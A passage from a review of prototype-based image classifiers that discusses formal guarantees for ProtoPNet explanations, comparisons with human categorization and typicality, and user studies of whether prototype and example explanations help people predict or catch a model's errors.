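Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, introduced the stricter standard by which ProtoPNet needs hundreds of similarities to guarantee the species of a bird: every image that fits the explanation must receive the same label. They illustrate it with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

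| Prototype | Highest similarity in the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network classifies the image as a royal. If the explanation shows only the strongest match, the royal's beak, a reader knows that this similarity is 8 and that no other is higher. But another image could have the same 8 for the royal's beak, 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the neck patch, with the other two similarities unchanged. The emperor would then win by 137 to 115. The same explanation would fit both images, although the network gives them different labels.

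Adding the second-strongest match, the neck patch at 3, guarantees the answer because every unlisted similarity can then be at most 3. In the worst case for the royal, the similarities are 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crest, so the emperor scores 81 and the royal 95. The added match shows that the best evidence for the emperor is weak, which a list of reasons for "royal" would leave out.

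ProtoPNet's explanations usually show about ten similarities. Soria and colleagues found that guaranteeing the prediction required an average of 24.9 for car models, 77.7 for breeds of cats and dogs, and 239.3 for bird species. Of their seven data sets, only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten, at 8.8. Wrong predictions needed more similarities than correct ones. For cars, the average was 140.6 for wrong predictions and 12.3 for correct ones, so an unusually long explanation could be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

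In 2026, Soria and colleagues applied the same standard to other kinds of network, including a version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype is a bell curve with its own width:

| Network | Bird species | Flowers | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPNet with bell curves | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

No network has the shortest explanations on all three data sets. A procedure designed for PIP-Net shortens its explanations to an average of 103 for flowers and 30 for cats and dogs. Most of PIP-Net's weights are zero, so the procedure can start with the few prototypes that affect the predicted class and then add only what is needed to rule out the other classes.

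Distances between the prototypes can also shorten an explanation. If a patch is 1 unit from a stored woodpecker's head, and that head is 5 units from a stored sparrow's head, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the sparrow's head, so the explanation doesn't need to list that distance exactly. In the 2025 experiments, this reasoning reduced the average explanation length from 41.4 to 8.7 for small photographs in ten broad categories. It worked badly for birds, where the explanation has to list pairs of patches and prototypes. Explaining a correct prediction took 671 pairs on average, and explaining a wrong one took all 98,000.

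Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading. This is too strong if it means that the displayed parts did not matter. A good reason for a decision does not have to rule out every alternative, and a guarantee of the decision has to hold even for combinations of similarities that no photograph would produce. Even a guarantee would not make the parts meaningful, because the calculation takes the similarities as given and could produce a guarantee for a bird classifier with car parts.

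### Human labels for photographs and words

A network's feature space could match human categories even if its explanations were unfaithful. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) tested whether it does for photographs in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*. They collected more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 images from ten categories, then used features from image-recognition networks to fit prototype and exemplar models to the labels people chose.

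Models that combined rich features with flexible rules predicted people's categorizations best, and simple prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. In many laboratory experiments with small artificial categories, by contrast, exemplar models usually did better. The result does not show that people store prototypes, because an average and a set of remembered cases lead to nearly the same answers when the photographs in each category form a compact cluster.

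Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, ran a related test on LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. They gave it several descriptions paired with the words they describe, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the vector from which the model produced its answer, in this case "moon". The objects described came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects that people have sorted into categories.

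Xu and colleagues classified each object by averaging the vectors of the other members of each category and choosing the category with the closest average. This prototype method matched the human label for 90.87% of the objects. It matched about 78% when the vectors came from FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The exemplar method compared the object with every other member and averaged the similarities within each category, with similarity falling exponentially with distance as in the generalised context model. It matched the human label for 87.46% of the objects. Xu and colleagues used the sensitivity, or steepness of that fall, that worked best, and it was so high that the closest few objects largely determined the answer. The result therefore favours averages over near neighbours for recovering the human labels from these vectors.

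The study by Xu and colleagues is weaker evidence about how people categorise. Each object had one agreed label, and the methods were scored on whether they matched it. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths instead tried to predict how people's answers were distributed, which is what psychologists usually ask of a model. Xu and colleagues also excluded objects that belonged to more than one category, along with small categories and subcategories, leaving 962 objects in 23 categories. This makes the test cleaner but removes many of the cases on which people are most likely to disagree, such as McCloskey and Glucksberg's bookends.

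Another of their tests shows that a model can agree well with people on categories but much less well on similarity. People had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted 52.4% of these choices. Guessing would give 33%, and differences between people limit any method to about 67.7%. The predictions failed most often when people's choices depended on colour, texture or shape. These are also the features a person sees first when comparing two patches of a bird, though a model that learns only from text might be expected to miss them.

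### Why correct labels leave typicality open

A classifier can match every human label and still get typicality wrong. Suppose two networks place four birds along a line, and that the average fish is at 30 in both:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Chicken | Penguin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in network A | 10 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Distance from the average | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | |
| Position in network B | 5 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
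| Distance from the average | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | |

The boundary between birds and fish is at 19.5, and both networks place all four birds on the correct side, so accuracy is 100% for each. If typicality is closeness to the average, network A ranks the sparrow and the robin first, as most people would, while network B ranks the chicken first and the robin last. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because it depends only on which side of the boundary each bird falls on.

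Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths recorded how many people chose each label, which provides more information, but mostly about borderline cases. In Hampton's account, the chance that people accept an item as a category member levels off near 100%, while its typicality can keep rising. Nearly everyone would call both a robin and a chicken a bird, so the proportion choosing that label would hardly distinguish them.

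Xu and colleagues studied differences within categories, using scales such as the size or speed of animals. They gave the model the two extremes of each scale, such as an ant and a whale for size, and placed the other animals between them. The order correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 in 48 of 52 tests, with a median of 0.82. The vectors therefore contain a lot of information about how members of a category differ. But these scales do not measure typicality, since a whale is extremely large without being an especially good example of an animal.

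In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested typicality more directly, using human data that included Rosch's 1975 ratings. The language models' clusters broadly matched people's categories, but the similarity between an item and its category's name was only modestly related to how typical people judged the item to be. As the two invented networks illustrate, a network can get the boundaries of categories mostly right and the order inside them much less so. The nearest-prototype rule suggests a slightly different measure, the item's distance from the average of the category's members, which may lie far from the category's name. Rosch and Mervis found that typical items lay near the centre of a map based on people's own similarity ratings, and this distance is the closest equivalent for a network.

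## Whether prototype explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can help someone in at least four ways, which studies often merge even though an explanation can succeed in one way and fail in another. People may like the explanation or say they trust it, agree that the two things it presents as similar look alike, be able to predict what the model will answer, or notice when the answer is wrong. Suppose a network mistakes a sparrow for a woodpecker and shows the sparrow's wing beside a stored woodpecker wing. A user could like the display, find the wings similar and correctly guess that the network answered "woodpecker" without noticing that the bird is a sparrow.

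### The first experiments on prototypical parts

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypical parts in a decision tree. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. Some studies covered GradCAM and BagNet, which explain a decision with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the important parts of an image. In the studies of prototype networks, participants saw photographs of birds without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

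Kim and colleagues tested simplified explanations because the originals were too complicated. The simplified versions are probably easier to follow. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision points, which people in pilot studies found overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed participants most of the path through the tree and let them make only the last two decisions. They also left out most of ProtoPNet's numbers.

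In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised this design, arguing that people use fine rating scales inconsistently, that the explanations did not show the similarity scores the network adds up, and that the rectangles around prototypes often included more of the picture than the network had matched. In their own experiments, they outlined the matching regions more closely and asked online workers to choose between options. They tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

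The workers judged whether prototypes showed a relevant part of the subject (1,304 pairs of prototypes) and whether prototypes resembled the patches they had matched (1,984 comparisons). They also guessed the network's answer from its explanation (607 explanations):

| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype similar to the patch | Network's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
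| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The same method can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Nearly nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes were acceptable on their own, but only about a third resembled the patches the model matched them to. People could nearly always guess ProtoPNet's answer, even though they did not find most of its matches similar.

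### Liking and trusting an explanation

People tend to like explanations that use examples. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-specialists, describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 people on a website where a program guesses what they are drawing. Those who saw similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always improve people's opinions, partly because they showed the program's limitations. An explanation can therefore get lower ratings because it reveals a fault.

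Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies also said they would give up explanations only for a model with 6.2% higher accuracy in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher accuracy in high-risk uses, such as driving. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several said they had expected a better score, and none said they had expected a worse one.

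People may not prefer the explanations that help them most. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared examples with explanations that show which features mattered. Eleven participants preferred the features and ten preferred the examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred the features performed better with the examples. The features were easier to take in, whereas the examples took more effort and encouraged more independent reasoning. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to choose a kind of explanation by asking people which they prefer.

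Preferences are also the main evidence for some newer methods. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains a trained classifier with artificial pictures instead of stored photographs. For each visual pattern that the classifier responds to, an image generator produces pictures that trigger a strong response, so the method needs no access to private training data. In an online questionnaire, people ranked three methods by how well their prototypes reflected the classifier's decision. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC.

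The lead is small, and the significance tests are hard to interpret. Borycki and colleagues report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent, which are 0.10 apart, but not between ProDG and EPIC, which are 0.35 apart. They also do not report how many people took part.

### Good examples and convincing matches

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on people seeing the similarity the network has measured, but in Davoodi and colleagues' experiments they usually did not. Even for TesNet, the best network, people judged only 43% of the matches to be similar, although these matches involved the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. The matches were even worse when the researchers allowed TesNet only one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal. It still classified about 88% of the photographs correctly, but its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched. The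 bird classifier with car parts had the same weakness.

Kim and colleagues compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores. The two were almost uncorrelated for ProtoTree (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, neither reliably different from zero. The ProtoPNet results are weak evidence either way, because the reported p-values match a correlation over only ten points.

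Song, Sethi and colleagues (*ProtoSSL*, 2026) asked medical readers to judge prototypes of electrocardiograms (heart traces). Their network learns prototypes from a large collection of traces without diagnoses. It then assigns each prototype to a diagnosis and replaces the prototype with the closest real trace from a patient who has that diagnosis. The comparison network learned its prototypes in the usual way, from traces labelled with diagnoses.

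Seven final-year medical students judged explanations for 20 traces that both networks had diagnosed correctly. They rated 91.4% of the new network's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary network. They found 82.9% of the new network's matches between a prototype and a patient's trace convincing, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary network. The p-value for each difference was 0.0156, the lowest possible in this test with seven people, which means all seven favoured the new network on both questions.

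The students' first question, whether a trace is a good example of its diagnosis, is close to the one Rosch asked about furniture and birds. The network with the better examples was slightly less accurate. It scored 0.881 on the full data set against 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses favours patterns that separate the diagnoses over patterns that represent them. This fits the iris rule, which separated two species perfectly with an unusually short petal. However, the new network had learned from a much larger collection of traces, and the students did not judge a network trained on that collection with diagnoses, so the extra data could explain some or all of the difference. The study also cannot show whether better examples help doctors catch mistakes, because it included only correct diagnoses.

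Borycki and colleagues tested matching differently. They showed people an image with alternative sets of prototypes, some from the classes the classifier had activated most strongly and some from random classes, and asked which set matched the image better. For everyday photographs, people chose correctly 73% of the time with ProDG, 59% with InfoDisent and 57% with EPIC. But ProDG generates complete pictures, whereas the other two methods show fragments. Someone who sees a generated tortoise next to a photograph of a tortoise can match them by recognising the animal, without learning which of its features the classifier used.

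### Predicting the model's answer

The 96% for ProtoPNet in Davoodi and colleagues' experiments is weaker evidence that people understand how it decides than it seems, because the task made the answer easy to find. Each explanation listed the ten strongest prototypes, with a relative confidence and a class number for each. If seven of the ten had the number 12, including the strongest, a participant could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's prototypes each came with three class numbers, which made this much harder and probably explains much of its lower score, 48.8%.

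The researchers also kept only images for which the ten strongest prototypes gave the same answer as the full set. For ProtoPool, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions on the bird photographs, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced 39%. The task therefore tested whether people could follow the network's last step, adding up the evidence, but not whether they knew why it scored two patches as similar or could predict its answer without seeing the scores. The earlier test, in which people matched recipes to the Bayesian Case Model's clusters, was harder in this respect because they had to compare the ingredients themselves.

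In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more strictly, using heatmaps instead of prototypes. They drew irregular lines and hid a peak or a valley in each. A simulated AI labelled lines with a hidden peak "A" and lines with a hidden valley "B". Random bumps of about the same size made the peak or valley hard to find without the heatmap, which marked its location but not its label. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback.

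Each participant was in one of four groups. In one, the heatmap marked the right place. In the others, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that it only partly overlapped the hidden feature:

| Overlap with the hidden feature | Correct predictions | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

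Guessing would give 50%, so the worst two kinds of explanation were almost useless. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance, and most could not say what the AI was detecting. People's ratings of the explanations were related to the accuracy of their predictions only in the group with perfect explanations. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether they have understood a partly wrong explanation.

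Baer and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence about prototypes, because nobody in it compared a new case with a stored one. But a similar fault occurs in ProtoPNet, whose enlarged maps can mark a region beside the pixels that produced the similarity. The experiment suggests that large errors of this kind would stop people from learning how the network works, while small ones might matter less. Researchers could test this directly by shifting the marked region in a prototype explanation by known amounts.

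### Catching wrong answers

In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was right:

| Explanation of a bird photograph | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. Those who saw ProtoPNet's explanations could distinguish right from wrong predictions to some extent, but those who saw ProtoTree's hardly could. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the problem was not that they failed to understand decision trees.

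Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias. But every participant saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations made people more trusting. People may tend to assume that a program is right even without an explanation. A group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, because the species names had been removed.

In another task, people saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM. Guessing would give 25%. For the prototype networks, the task included only images that the network had classified correctly, so it did not test whether people would reject the network's mistakes.

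The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that both rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

The choice of examples can make a difference. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. A neural network labelled each digit, and a separate program found three training images with the same label to show as an explanation. For one group of participants, it chose the new image's nearest neighbours. For the other, it chose images close to a prototype of the digit, which was the median of all its training images, pixel by pixel:

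**score of a training image = sum of its squared differences from the prototype, counted in the regions that matter for that digit**

The program shows the three images with the lowest scores. The formula does not use the new image, so if the program ranks every training image of a digit, it shows the same three whenever the network labels an image as that digit. The experiment therefore came close to comparing the most similar cases with the most typical ones, if typicality means closeness to the class median.

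Typical examples of the predicted class can make a classifier's mistake easier to spot than the examples most similar to the input. Suppose a network misclassifies a sloppy 1 as a 7. Its nearest neighbours among the 7s will be sloppy 7s that look like a 1, so the label seems reasonable. Three well-formed 7s make it easier to see that the new digit does not belong with them.

The 98 participants each judged 36 digits, half of which the network had labelled wrongly. They rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5:

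| | Nearest neighbours | Images near the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Accurate judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The images near the prototype made people more doubtful of wrong labels and hardly affected their ratings of correct ones. The images did not make people find the explanations more helpful, trust the system more or feel more satisfied, so a study that measured only these opinions would have missed the benefit.

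This is the best evidence that typical examples help people catch errors, though the improvement is modest and comes from one set of clean, centred digits. It also does not show that a prototype-based classifier would help, because the network chose its label without using the three images. Such examples can be useful for checking a label even when they do not explain how the network chose it.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a program that drives a simulated racing car. Twenty-five people saw prototypes, which were situations representing each of the program's actions, and another 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures but did not raise their overall confidence. The study did not test rules, so it does not show whether prototypes help more than a rule would.

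### ProtoScore and measurement without people

User studies take time and money, so some researchers try to measure the quality of prototypes automatically. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, propose ProtoScore, which calculates nine scores and averages them with equal weight. One score, compactness, favours small sets. With M prototypes, it is

**compactness = e^(−0.08 × (M − 1)),**

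which gives 0.79 for four prototypes and 0.49 for ten. Other scores measure how often a case and its prototype receive the same label, how little the prototypes change when the training is repeated, and how well they cover the clusters in the data.

The average score can hide a serious weakness. On a set of heart traces, one model scored 1.00 for agreement between the labels of cases and prototypes but 0.00 for covering the clusters, because none of its prototypes was close enough to a cluster's centre. Its overall score was 0.59. Monke and colleagues therefore advise users to look at the individual scores and decide which matter for their purpose.

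Some of the scores also depend on the arbitrary scale of the latent space. ProtoScore calculates "confidence" as e^(−average distance from a case to its closest prototype). If that distance is 0.4, the score is 0.67. If every coordinate in the latent space doubled and the later layers adjusted to compensate, users would see the same answers and prototypes, but the distance would rise to 0.8 and the score would fall to 0.45.

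Monke and colleagues leave out two properties because they require user studies: whether an explanation fits what a person already knows, and whether it suits that person's needs. The medical students' judgments of heart traces concerned the first. A distance in latent space cannot show whether a doctor would accept a trace as a good example of its diagnosis. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between automatic scores of how well GradCAM's heatmaps located the object and people's confidence in the prediction. Monke and colleagues recommend using ProtoScore to help discard poor prototypes before a user study, but a high score does not predict that people will understand the model or catch its errors.

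### A rule, a prototype or several exemplars

Karolczak and Stefanowski, among others, expect explanations by similarity to suit people because people categorise by similarity. A fair test of this claim would keep the model the same and change only the explanation. The lender with two prototypes shows how, because its nearest-prototype rule is equivalent to a linear rule. Suppose that it refuses an applicant who earns $20,000 and has $30,000 in savings. Researchers could assign people at random to four groups:

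| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Rule | Savings plus twice the income come to $70,000, and approval requires more than $80,000. |
| Prototype | The applicant is closer to the average refused applicant ($10,000 income, $10,000 savings) than to the average approved one ($50,000 income, $30,000 savings). |
| Exemplars | Six past applicants, with their incomes, savings and the model's decisions. |
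| None | The decision alone. |

The rule and the prototype both describe this model exactly, so neither explanation is more accurate or faithful than the other. Everyone would then predict the model's decisions on new applicants and look for its mistakes. If people did better with the prototype than with the rule, explanations by similarity would have an advantage. If they did better still with the exemplars, the advantage would come from seeing individual cases rather than a summary of them.

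An advantage for prototype explanations would not show that the benefit comes from how people categorise, because an example might help simply by being concrete. Some people tend to look for rules and others learn individual cases, so researchers could first give everyone a separate sorting task. If the benefit does come from how people categorise, explanations by similarity should be most helpful to people who sort by similarity themselves.

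Existing studies cover parts of this design. Kim and colleagues compared a network that adds up similarities with one that uses a tree, but the two models had different tasks. Ford and Keane kept the model the same and compared typical cases with similar ones, but did not include a rule. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, covers a study that comes closer, comparing explanations by rules with explanations by examples. Both improved how well people and the AI performed together, and the difference between them was not significant. People trusted the rules more when making decisions, but trusted the examples more in simplified substitute tasks.

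According to the survey's summary, that study did not separate a single prototype from several exemplars, so the comparison is incomplete. A non-significant difference also does not prove that rules and examples work equally well. But if explanations by similarity had a large natural advantage, it should have appeared in a direct comparison with rules.
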